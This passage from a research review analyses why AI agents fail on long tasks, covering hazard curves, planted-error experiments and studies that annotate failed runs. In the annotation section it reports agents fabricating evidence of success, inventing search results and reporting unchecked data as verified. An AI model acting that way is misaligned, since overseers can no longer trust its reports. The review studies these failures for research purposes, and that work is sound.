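| 1 hour | 90% | 37% | 64% | 64% |
| 2 hours | 82% | 14% | 48% | 40% |
| 4 hours | 67% | 2% | 34% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 45% | under 0.1% | 22% | 3% |

In the pooled results, the success rate at eight hours is about eight times as high as a constant hazard predicts. The pooled hazard falls from 0.55 per hour at the start to 0.36 at one hour and about 0.10 at eight hours, because almost all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. A Weibull curve through the one-hour and eight-hour results has a k of 0.57, close to the value Ord gives for real agents, even though the agent in this example never becomes less likely to fail as it works.

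Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper, but his February revision does not return to the point.

Difficulty varies enough in METR's suite for the effect to matter. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses the results with a model from educational testing that gives each task its own difficulty. Among tasks that take people the same time, one standard deviation in difficulty is equivalent to making a task 4.7 times as long, and two are equivalent to making it about 23 times as long.

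If the hazard is constant on every task, and hazards at any given length are spread in a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of a factor of 4.7, the pooled 80% horizon would be about 18% of the 50% horizon. A Weibull curve with k = 0.66 would give the same ratio, and that k is inside Hamilton's range for the strongest models. This doesn't establish that the hazard is constant on each task. The factor of 4.7 includes errors in the recorded human times, and it comes from a model that assumes a logistic curve for each task. But because constant hazards could also produce a k of this size, it is not evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they go on.

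The spread also changes what an 80% horizon means. For a recent model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, the same reanalysis puts the 80% horizon at around 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but at about 5 minutes for a task picked at random. METR's figure is 42 minutes. The reanalysis first described this as the horizon for an average task. A METR researcher replied that the fit pools every task of a given length, so the figure is closer to the horizon for a random task, and the reanalysis's author accepted the correction. That still leaves a gap between 42 and 5 minutes, and another METR analyst suspects that much of it comes from poor estimates of how long the tasks take humans.

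The difference between humans and models is hard to interpret because the human curve pools people with different skills. All the curves also pool different tasks, and both kinds of pooling lower k. The human value of 0.37 could still partly reflect better error correction, as Hamilton and Ord suggest, but success rates by task length are not enough to distinguish that from the effect of a more varied group of workers.

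### A wider range of work

METR's tasks are mostly technical, and success may decline differently in other kinds of work. Khanal and colleagues built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with equal numbers in four bands of estimated human time. They tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and gave each model three attempts at every task in each of two set-ups, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. The models range from Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 billion parameters, to Kimi K2.5, with a trillion, but do not include the strongest proprietary systems.

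In the simpler set-up, mean success fell from 76% on tasks of up to 5 minutes to 60% at 5 to 30 minutes and 51% at 30 to 120 minutes. It did not fall further on tasks of two hours or more, where it was 52%. DeepSeek V3 fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 80% on the longest, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 25% to 8%.

The decline depended heavily on the kind of work. Khanal and colleagues also scored each run by the weighted share of subtasks the agent completed. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research, and only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need 4 to 8 tool calls from an agent, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The person presumably spends much of the document task reading, which an agent does in a single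 step.

This fits the idea that risk grows with the number of steps or decisions, not with the time a person would take. It also means that combining the three kinds of work creates another task mix effect. The longest software tasks are much harder for agents than the longest document tasks, so a single curve through both doesn't describe either kind accurately.

Some of the decline may also come from the test conditions. The software running the agents stopped any run that used more than 120,000 tokens of input or made the same call three times within six steps. Long runs are more likely to reach the token limit, and the repetition rule may have stopped agents that would have escaped from a loop.

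### Does success fall faster than geometrically?

Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability declines faster with task length than it would if every step carried the same independent risk of failure. Under that constant risk, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks. Khanal and colleagues treat tasks of 30 to 120 minutes as four times as long, so they predict a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the observed rate was 22.2%. For Mistral Nemo, they treat tasks of 5 to 30 minutes as twice as long as the shortest ones and predict 28.6%, but the observed rate was 12.1%.

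These multipliers assume that task length doubles with each duration band, but the bands are much further apart in human time. Any task of 30 minutes or more is at least six times as long as any task of 5 minutes or less, and any task of two hours or more is at least 24 times as long. If the hazard were constant per human minute, the success rate could therefore be no higher than the short-task rate to the 6th power in the 30-minute band and to the 24th power in the two-hour band.

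| Model | Up to 5 min | 30–120 min | Most a constant hazard allows | 2 hours or more | Most a constant hazard allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 84.8% | 64% | 79.8% | 17% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 78.8% | 73% | 66.7% | 28% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 22.2% | 19% | 34.3% | 0.1% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 12.1% | 2% | 8.1% | under 0.1% |

In both bands, all ten models succeeded more often than a constant hazard rate would predict, usually by a wide margin. As tasks got longer in human minutes, success rates fell far more slowly than geometrically, as they do in METR's data. The two examples, Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air, are also unusual by the paper's own standard, because they were the only models that fell below its prediction at 30 to 120 minutes. At 5 to 30 minutes, six of the ten models did, one of them only just.

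A fairer test would use the number of steps each task requires, since the claim is about risk per step. Khanal and colleagues estimated that number for every task but did not use it in their comparison. Success could still fall faster than geometrically as the number of steps grows in software engineering, where longer tasks need many more calls.

They attribute the supposed extra decline to correlated errors, arguing that an agent that has made one mistake tends to persist in it. But clustering a fixed number of errors makes error-free runs more common, as the earlier comparison of clustered and scattered errors showed. They correctly derive that positive correlation makes the number of errors vary more from run to run, but then conclude that fewer runs will have no errors. Greater variation around the same average usually means that more runs will have none. On tasks where any error is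 fatal, success falls faster than geometrically only if the error rate rises with task length, and correlation does not make it rise.

Khanal and colleagues also cite failures early in the task, which they call a direct sign of correlated errors. The share of runs that ended before the agent had completed even one subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. A simpler explanation is that every task has between three and six subtasks whatever its length, so the first subtask of a two-hour task is generally bigger than the first subtask of a five-minute one.

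The early failures are better evidence on whether agents fail through accumulated small errors or single large failures. GLM-4.5 Air failed about 33% of the longest tasks, so roughly three quarters of its failures came with nothing completed. If most runs made steady progress until their small errors exceeded some tolerance, we would expect more of the failures to come after part of the task was completed. This doesn't prove that the runs went wrong early, because the scoring depends on the files an agent leaves behind. An agent that researched competently for forty steps and broke down before writing its report would also be scored as having completed nothing.

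### Measuring breakdowns

Khanal and colleagues tried to detect breakdowns, which they call meltdowns, from the sequence of tools an agent uses. For every five consecutive tool calls, they computed entropy, a measure of variety that is zero when all five calls use the same tool. They counted a meltdown when the entropy exceeded 1.711 bits and was higher than it had been five steps earlier. On the longest tasks, they counted meltdowns in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, but in at most 4% of any other model's. Since these two models had the highest partial-credit scores on those tasks, they concluded that strong models attempt more ambitious strategies and sometimes lose control of them.

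The strongest models may meet the meltdown threshold simply because they use a wider range of tools. Five calls to three different tools give at most 1.52 bits of entropy, while five calls to four tools give 1.92. The threshold lies between these values, so a run counts as a meltdown whenever the agent uses four or more different tools in five calls after a less varied stretch. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, searches the web, and writes and tests code would meet this condition while working normally.

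The measure also misses the most familiar kind of breakdown, getting stuck in a loop. An agent that repeats one call forever has an entropy of zero, and one that alternates between two tools never exceeds one bit. Khanal and colleagues mention repeated calls to the same tool as an example of strong models losing control, but such calls would lower the entropy. They set the threshold automatically from 1,590 runs on short tasks and left checking the flagged runs against human labels and actual failures for future work. The 19% figure therefore measures how often tool use suddenly became more varied, and the true rate of breakdown could be higher or lower.

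Their notepad test gives some indirect evidence about whether forgetting causes breakdowns. In the second set-up, the agent could save notes that then appeared in its instructions at every later step. If agents failed long tasks mainly because they forgot what they had found, the notes should have helped. No model's partial-credit score improved on tasks longer than 30 minutes, and Kimi K2.5's fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Forgetting could still be a problem, because the notes had drawbacks that may have offset any benefit. Writing them used up steps, they filled the context, and an agent that saved a false belief would have read it again at every later step.

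## Experiments that plant or isolate errors

An experiment can show whether one error causes the next by keeping the task the same and varying the errors. Success rates by task length and Rahman and colleagues' step labels cannot show this, because they come from tasks that differ in difficulty.

### A long task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task whose difficulty comes almost entirely from its length. The model receives a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct answers are 88, 57 and −7. Because the words supply the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, the model only has to carry out the steps.

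The researchers tested open-weight Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors, which implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn.

The first turn is an easy baseline, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to repeat the number it looks up. Later turns also require addition, but models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers when each skill was tested separately. Their accuracy fell slowly when they kept a running total of numbers given to them directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Sinha and colleagues conclude that models struggle to keep track of the total while doing something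 else.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a follow-up on the same sizes of Qwen3, gave models an easier total to track, a counter that goes up by one at each step. The models tracked this counter correctly where tracking the running sum had failed. Inserting blocks of extra text into the context harmed their tracking of the counter far more than their processing of the current step.

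Larger models lasted many more turns, although the task requires no knowledge that the smaller ones lack. Sinha and colleagues saw no sign that the benefit of size was shrinking, but they had at most four sizes from any one family and chose not to fit a trend.

### Planting errors in the history

The models' accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong, so the decline means that new mistakes became more frequent. The cause might have been the growing context or the model's reaction to its own earlier mistakes.

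To find out, they replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1. They attribute this to the long context, though the easy first turn may account for some of the gap. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further when they planted more errors. Since the task, the turn and the context length stayed the same, this further drop is direct evidence of self-conditioning.

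Increasing model size solved only the context problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they still got worse as the planted errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which may be another mistake when the history is full of them.

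Earlier wrong answers had little effect on the accuracy of thinking models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step still became less accurate after earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving the task, not for continuing the text plausibly. The second is that the software removes earlier reasoning from the context, so the model approaches each turn afresh. In the reasoning they inspected, the models did not refer to earlier answers.

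Their attempts to repair ordinary models also suggest that the visible record causes the damage. Models lasted longer when the context contained only the most recent turns. Telling them to recheck the previous total was less effective. Gemma3 models improved at first but used up their context sooner, while thinking Qwen3 models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

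Models can also copy a specific mistake. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), accuracy dropped by 10 to 42% after one planted mistake and by 24 to 62% after five. When seven open-weight models answered a multiple-choice science question incorrectly, they repeated a mistake from the context more than 75% of the time. The running-sum task gives the model a new number to add each turn, so it has less chance to reuse an old answer. Self-conditioning there looks more like a general loss of accuracy, whereas the repetition in *Pigeonholing* resembles the loops agents get stuck in.

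In 2025, Sinha and colleagues also tested how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six. If GPT-5's error rate was constant and it never corrected itself, it made about one error every 9,750 steps. Since a 2025 model could carry out a simple plan for thousands of steps, failures on agent tasks of 20 or 50 steps probably have causes other than an inability to follow a plan.

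Newer models still do worse on longer sequences when the steps are harder. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, the latter running in Claude Code, scored about a fifth as high on 13-step sequences as on short ones. Astra's score fell least when it ran in OpenAI's Codex. This benchmark doesn't plant errors, so it can't show whether self-conditioning contributes to the decline.

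### Errors that outlast the record

A wrong total in the running-sum task exists only in the text, but an agent's mistake may also delete a file or rename an account, and cleaning the history does not undo that. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) separates errors in the record from errors in the environment by changing each while the other stays the same. As its title states, removing an error from the record makes matters worse if the error remains in the environment. This seriously limits the repair that worked for Sinha and colleagues. In the Alex Turner run, an agent with no memory of renaming its account would have had even less chance of working out why nobody replied.

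Sinha and colleagues looked for signs of self-conditioning in more realistic work. They searched failed runs that other researchers had annotated, looking for ones in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that about 20% of failures resembled self-conditioning on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on the simulated shopping site WebShop, and 48% on the text-based household tasks of ALFWorld. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it has no better idea, whether or not it can see the first one, so these shares are better evidence of how common repetition is than of what causes it.

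### The same model on the same task

An agent's runs on the same task differ by chance even when nobody intervenes, because the model draws each token at random from a set of likely ones. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) treats this variation as a natural experiment, using data from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in office and technical software. Twenty-two models attempted each task three times. All three runs failed for 65% of model-task pairs, and all three succeeded for 12.5%. Lee studied the remaining 22.5%, in which the same model both passed and failed the same task, so neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain the difference.

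For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. A run's adherence to this "canonical path" is the number of tools that appear in both the run and the list, divided by the number that appear in either. If the list has four tools and a run uses three of them plus one other, its adherence is 3/5, or 0.6. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task. In Lee's regression, a difference of that size is associated with a chance of success about 5 percentage points higher.

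Calls to tools outside the list (off-path calls) also came in clusters. The next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path after an off-path call than after an on-path one, and the baseline rate was 18.1%. Successful and failed runs kept to the list almost equally well through the first half, and most of the gap appeared in the last quarter. Lee infers that agents drift away gradually and that no single early mistake decides the outcome.

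Adherence is too crude a measure to support that inference. It records only the names of tools, so an agent that uses the right tool to change the wrong record still counts as on the path. If this happens early, the run may fail without lowering adherence in the first half. The list also includes tools that agents normally use at the end, such as the one that writes the output file. If a run never gets that far, its adherence will fall behind in the last quarter, whatever went wrong earlier.

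Lee's own example looks more like an early breakdown than gradual drift. The task was to create a milestone on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the successful run took six steps. A failed run by the same model, GLM-4.6, made the same first five choices. At the sixth step it fetched a web page instead of writing the file, then made 32 more off-path calls and stopped without writing anything. The two runs split about a sixth of the way through the failed one. This pair's gap in adherence was far larger than average, so it may not be typical.

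The clustering is also weak evidence that each deviation makes the next more likely, because an off-path call is not necessarily an error. An agent reading a long document with an unusual tool may have good reason to call that tool five times in a row. The increase was 20.7 points in successful runs and 24.7 in failed ones, so most of the clustering occurs even when the run succeeds.

The study gives good evidence that chance events during a run often decide whether a capable agent succeeds. Its evidence that leaving the path causes failure is weaker, because chance also affects everything else in the run. For example, misreading a file at step four might lead an agent both to try unusual tools and to fail. Lee found no relation between the first tool chosen and the outcome, which makes it less likely that successful and failed runs differed from the very start. But Lee acknowledges that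 something unobserved could cause both adherence and success. To address this, Lee proposes copying a run three quarters of the way through, letting one copy continue, and steering the other back towards the usual tools.

The same gap affects Lee's practical estimate that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. The estimate assumes that a restarted run reaches the adherence of a successful one. But adherence after a plain restart would again vary by chance, and runs in these mixed pairs succeeded about 49% of the time, so the gain might be only half as large.

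### Actions that change something

A needless refund usually does more harm than a needless search, but Lee treats every off-path call alike. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared mutating actions, which change the environment (for example, by cancelling a booking), with non-mutating actions, which only gather information. They used τ-bench, where an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Mutating actions made up 14 to 18% of steps.

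For each run, they counted how many more or fewer actions of each kind the agent took than a correct reference solution. They then estimated how much each extra or missing action reduced the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

| Model | Shop: mutating | Shop: non-mutating | Airline: mutating | Airline: non-mutating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65% | 1% | 87% | 4% |
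| Qwen3-Thinking | 55% | 2% | 91% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% | 9% | 96% | 19% |

If an agent would otherwise succeed 75% of the time, cutting its odds of success by 87% lowers its success rate to 28%, and cutting them by 96% lowers it to 11%. The paper's abstract assigns the shop's and the airline's ranges to the wrong domains.

Part of this large contrast comes from how τ-bench grades runs. It checks whether the database ends up in the right state, and an agent that makes one change too many or too few will usually leave it in the wrong one. Errors in the benchmark's tasks and reference solutions also contribute. Cuadron and colleagues found that these errors limited scores on the airline tasks to about 70%, so τ-bench may have failed some agents for correct actions that the reference solutions lacked. The regression also pools tasks of different difficulty, which Lee's comparison avoids.

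The result also doesn't show that the agent's mistake occurred at the mutating step. An agent may misread the refund policy and so never issue a refund that is due, which counts as a missing mutating action even though the error was in reading. The count also misses the error when a run cancels the wrong booking, because the number of mutating actions is still right. The regression supports the claim that errors tend to matter once they affect an action that changes something. An agent can misunderstand a request for many steps and still recover if it has not yet acted on the misunderstanding.

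Cuadron and colleagues also tested a safeguard that reminds the agent of the rules before a mutating action and asks the simulated customer to confirm it. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, Qwen3-Thinking's success rate rose from 58% to 68% with reminders, to 68.7% with confirmation, and to 78.7% with both. On the shop tasks, each measure alone raised it from 66.9% to over 80%, but both together raised it only to 77.7%. Stronger models gained less, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse on the corrected shop tasks. They did not try the same reminders before non-mutating actions, so the trial is stronger evidence that the safeguard helps than that it works best before mutating actions.

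### Replacing one token

An earlier experiment on mathematics problems traced wrong answers to single tokens. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, took 200 wrong solutions by the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, half to school problems and half to harder competition problems. They had the model write 64 new continuations from each token in a solution and counted how many reached the right answer. They called a token critical if it was the first from which all 64 continuations failed and fewer than 5% succeeded from each later token. In one solution the critical token was "owed", and the model did much better when it had to use a word such as "paid" instead.

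They found such a token in 199 of the 200 solutions. That alone is not surprising, because every wrong solution eventually states a wrong answer, and by then few continuations can succeed. In a more informative test, they returned to the critical token and forced the model to choose a different one. The model then reached the right answer about 30% of the time on the first try, and at least one of 64 tries succeeded for more than 90% of the problems. Changing a single token could therefore raise the chance of success from almost none to a substantial level.

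The critical token differed from the one that people marked as the error in 65% of the school problems and 87% of the competition problems. In the competition problems, it came before the marked error 56 times and after it 31 times. Dating a failure by its first obvious error may therefore place it too late or too early.

These tokens are close to fatal errors, but only for the model tested. With 64 failures in 64 attempts, the true chance of recovery could still be as high as about 5%. Llama 3 also wrote its solutions without the long reasoning in which newer models go back and revise their work, so a stronger model might recover from the same token. The 30% figure is also consistent with small errors piling up, because most attempts still failed after the token was replaced. Some of these solutions may already have been going wrong before the critical token.

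### Rising and falling hazard

Sinha and colleagues found that errors become more frequent as a run goes on, while Hamilton's curves show a hazard that falls with task length. The two findings are about different quantities, so they don't necessarily conflict.

The error rate can rise without the hazard rising. Self-conditioning starts only after a first error, so it can raise the hazard only on tasks that tolerate some errors. It can't explain why Qwen3-32B made its first error within 15 turns. On tasks where the first error is fatal, the largest models that Sinha and colleagues tested would have kept a low hazard, because their accuracy after 100 error-free turns was nearly perfect.

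The units also differ, because Sinha and colleagues count steps, while Hamilton uses the time a task takes a person. Suppose the hazard rises slightly with each step, with a shape parameter k of 1.2, and the number of steps grows with the square root of human time. A task that takes a person four times as long then takes an agent twice as many steps. In human time, the shape parameter is 1.2 × 0.5, or 0.6, so the hazard appears to fall. These numbers are illustrative, but 0.6 is about the value Ord gives for real agents. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* draws the same distinction between its own measure, the hazard on trivial steps, and METR's.

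The experiments also differ from METR's suite in the mix of tasks. Each turn of the running-sum task is about as hard as the next, whereas METR's suite mixes easy and hard tasks, which can hide a hazard that rises on every task. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half hard, each with k = 1.2, and that success falls to 37% at 10 hours on the easy tasks and at one hour on the hard ones. The pooled success rate is 65% at one hour and 23% at eight, and a Weibull curve through those two points has a k of 0.59, which implies a falling hazard.

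The models also differ. Sinha and colleagues found self-conditioning in models that answer directly but not in the Qwen3 thinking models, and most of the strongest agents METR has measured reason before they act. This difference can explain only some of the conflict, because Hamilton found k below 1 for every model he fitted, including early ones that did not reason first. The difference in units and the mix of tasks therefore probably account for much of the falling hazard in METR's data.

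## What failed runs look like step by step

Planting errors in a run shows what effect a mistake can have. To learn which mistakes agents make on their own, researchers have read thousands of complete runs and marked where each one went wrong. They agree that the damaging mistake often comes long before the run ends and that agents seldom repair it. They agree less on whether a failed run contains one such mistake or several.

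### Where the first mistake falls

Rahman and colleagues examined the largest collection, 2,518 runs, in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Of these, 1,851 were on TerminalBench, where agents carry out computing tasks by typing commands; 565 were on SWE-bench, where they fix reported faults in real software; and 102 were on BixBench, where they analyse biological data. Two people looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if it committed the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and led away from a solution. The researchers selected 1,423 of these runs for a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

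*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,794 runs on 89 TerminalBench tasks by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked each failed run and decided the final labels. They recorded when the decisive error occurred, meaning the error that determined the failure, which need not be the agent's first.

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of agents answering research questions. For each run, one instance of Claude followed a written protocol and looked for the earliest fault that contributed to the failure.

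| Kind of work | Failed runs | What the annotators dated | Median position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks | 541 | First mistake | Step 7 (median run: 24 steps) |
| Software repair | 306 | First mistake | Step 14 (median run: 23 steps) |
| Biological data analysis | 38 | First mistake | Step 2.5 (median run: 9.5 steps) |
| Terminal tasks | 1,184 | Decisive error | Step 7 (median run: 27 steps) |
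| Research questions | 95 | Earliest contributing fault | 18% of the way through |

The two sets of terminal tasks give the same median, but this is weak confirmation because both studies took many of their runs from a public dataset called CodeTracer, and their samples probably overlap. In software repair, the first mistake typically came after the middle of the run, so failures do not always start early.

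An early mistake also doesn't prove that a single error caused the run to fail. Agents often continue long after a mistake, and the longer they continue, the earlier the mistake falls as a fraction of the run. In the Alex Turner run, the bad decision fell in the first fifth only because the agent then waited for 81 turns.

When a run contains several mistakes, the first also tends to come early by chance. If three mistakes fall at random points, the first typically comes 21% of the way through the run, and if there are four, 16%. Wang and colleagues' figure of 18% would therefore fit runs with three or four scattered mistakes as well as runs with a single early one. This objection is weaker against Zhao and colleagues, who dated the error that decided the outcome, but their annotators knew how the run ended when they judged which error that was.

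### Recovery depends on feedback

In Rahman and colleagues' sample, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs that contained a mistake. The rate was 72% in software repair but only 19% in terminal tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A software agent can see from a failing test that something is wrong and from a passing test that the repair worked, while a terminal often gives no comparable signal. The terminal tasks may also have been harder.

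Noticing a mistake seems to make little difference to whether an agent recovers from it. A Gemini model read the agents' written reasoning and, in 38.5% of the runs with a mistake, found no sign that the agent ever recognised it. In both software repair and terminal tasks, agents that noticed their mistake recovered at a rate within two percentage points of those that did not. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and noticing directional because the samples were smaller than in the rest of the study.

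If feedback matters this much, the recovery rate in the three-state model depends on the environment as well as the agent. A forecast that uses the recovery rate from software tasks with good tests would be too optimistic about work that nobody checks until the end.

Zhao and colleagues also identified when the agent reached "lock-in", after which it never got back on course, and when failure first became visible. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16. But the median gap between the error and lock-in within a run was only one step. Both came at the same step in 39% of the failed runs, while in a fifth the agent had more than ten steps to recover.

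An error can stay hidden for many steps. In one example, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without printing anything. The agent assumed the command had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. Only at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository, did it learn that it wasn't in one.

The annotators placed lock-in at step 6, when the agent had committed to the wrong folder. But the agent could apparently still have moved the finished pages at step 23. Lock-in therefore marks when an agent stopped reconsidering, which may be long before the task becomes impossible. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that "unrecoverable" means only that they saw no recovery from the error. Some of their decisive errors were probably recoverable, but the agent never repaired them.

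After lock-in, only 18% of the failed runs ended quickly. In 24%, the agent kept trying to repair the wrong problem, for a median of 21 more steps. In 15%, it repeated the same failing approach, and in 28%, it mostly ran checks that could no longer change the result. In the remaining 15%, it mainly produced false evidence that it had succeeded. When agents fabricated success, they began at or after lock-in 84% of the time. Much of what looks like a breakdown late in a run may therefore result from an ordinary mistake made earlier.

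Visible error signals appeared in about the same share of successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). Among runs with these signals, agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. Part of this gap arises because, for failed runs, Zhao and colleagues counted only responses before lock-in, which left the agent very few steps in which to respond.

Their sample may also contain too few breakdowns. They left out runs that timed out or ended abnormally, mostly because of problems with the surrounding software. An agent stuck in a loop is more likely than others to run out of time.

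### A false belief that the agent keeps

In many of these runs, the agent forms one wrong belief early on, keeps it, and then works sensibly from it. Neither of the two usual explanations fits. The later steps are not separate small errors, because most of them would have been right if the belief had been true, and the agent has not broken down, because its work remains coherent. In the three-state model, this is a contaminated run with a low recovery rate.

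Zhao and colleagues found that the most common cause of a decisive error was a false premise, an assumption about the task or the computer that the agent had not checked. False premises accounted for 30.7% of failures, lack of knowledge for 24.0%, and neglect of a stated requirement for 14.9%. Overall, the researchers judged that 57.9% of decisive errors came from ignoring, forgetting or misreading information that was already available, and 32.8% from a lack of knowledge or skill.

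In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared directory with particular access rights. It tried to use sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got an error because sudo was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the directory. It then created one in another location, set the access rights correctly and checked them carefully. The directory was in the wrong place, but almost every step after the false inference was competent.

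Wang and colleagues saw agents keep and reuse a faulty belief or plan in 74 of their 95 runs. The original fault was most often a bad decision made with adequate information (42% of runs). In another 26%, the fault began when an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never carried out. In 11%, it began when an agent misread or overlooked an observation.

In 68 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to check results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

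Agents tried to respond to a problem in 34 runs. No response fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, an agent stuck in a loop made a new plan that changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop. Because the sample contained only failed runs, these counts do not show that agents' corrections rarely work. A correction that fully worked would often have made the run succeed, which would have kept that run out of the sample.

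The annotator judged that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the annotator judged that the agent would probably have repeated the fault, because the problem was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop. Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents to test these judgements.

A false belief can produce many wrong steps, so a failed run can seem to contain more independent errors than it does. Rahman and colleagues had a Gemini model classify each mistake as either fresh or a consequence of an earlier one. Fresh mistakes fell from 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Errors of reasoning and planning made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, rose from 24% to 45%. A second model agreed moderately well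 with the Gemini model on which mistakes were fresh.

This differs from self-conditioning because an agent with a false belief may still carry out each later step as accurately as before, given what it believes. Hiding its earlier errors would help only if that also made it check the belief.

### One error or several

Even after allowing for such consequences, runs that go wrong often contain more than one fresh mistake. In the terminal and software runs with at least one mistake, Rahman and colleagues' annotators marked an average of 6.4 wrong steps. About 45% of these were fresh mistakes, based on the shares the Gemini model gave for each type of mistake. That makes about three fresh mistakes per run, although a few very long runs may raise the average. The first alone might have been enough to make a run fail, and the agent might have made the others while already working on the wrong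 problem.

Failed runs with no identifiable mistake might seem better evidence that small errors accumulate. In 588 runs, about 43% of all failures in the sample, annotators marked no step as wrong. The share was 50% in software repair, 43% in terminal tasks and 28% in biological data analysis. Rahman and colleagues interpret these runs as failures that built up gradually through several weak decisions.

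That is possible, but the labels do not identify the weak decisions. The annotators may have missed a mistake, or the agent may have misread something without taking an action that met their definition of a mistake. The task may also have been too hard for the agent from the start, so that it worked reasonably and still failed. Accumulated small errors could account for up to about two fifths of the failures, but nobody has shown that they account for most of those 588.

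In the same study, the last step looked correct in about 84% of failed software and terminal runs. In about half of those runs, every step looked correct, so the last one had to as well. These runs also inflate the 84% figure, which Rahman and colleagues take as a sign that failures are silent.

Wang and colleagues counted second faults directly, but they give two totals. In one passage, they report 34 runs in which a second, causally independent fault contributed to the failure. In another, they report 26 such runs, plus eight with a secondary fault in the software around the agents. The total of 34 probably includes those eight, but they don't say so. The share of failed runs with more than one recorded fault is therefore either 27% or 36%.

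On either count, most of the 95 runs had a single recorded fault. This is evidence that runs fail through one error rather than many, but the protocol made single-fault records likely. It limited each run to one main chain of events and an optional secondary chain, so it could not record a run that failed through five minor faults. A model also decided whether two faults were independent.

Faults in the surrounding software can cause failures that have little to do with the agent. Wang and colleagues ran a text search on all 58 runs by Magentic-One, one of the systems they studied. In 45% of them, the model provider's content filter had blocked a request and stopped the agent that coordinated the others. Because this finding comes from a text search, it does not depend on anyone's interpretation of the runs. In nearly all of the affected runs, the surrounding program then printed a final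 answer that no agent had written. People who had labelled the same runs earlier mostly blamed one of the other agents.

### How failures change as tasks get longer

Most of these studies compare runs on tasks of whatever length their benchmark contains. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) deliberately lengthened tasks, either by inserting extra steps that even a perfect agent would need or by joining several tasks together. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.

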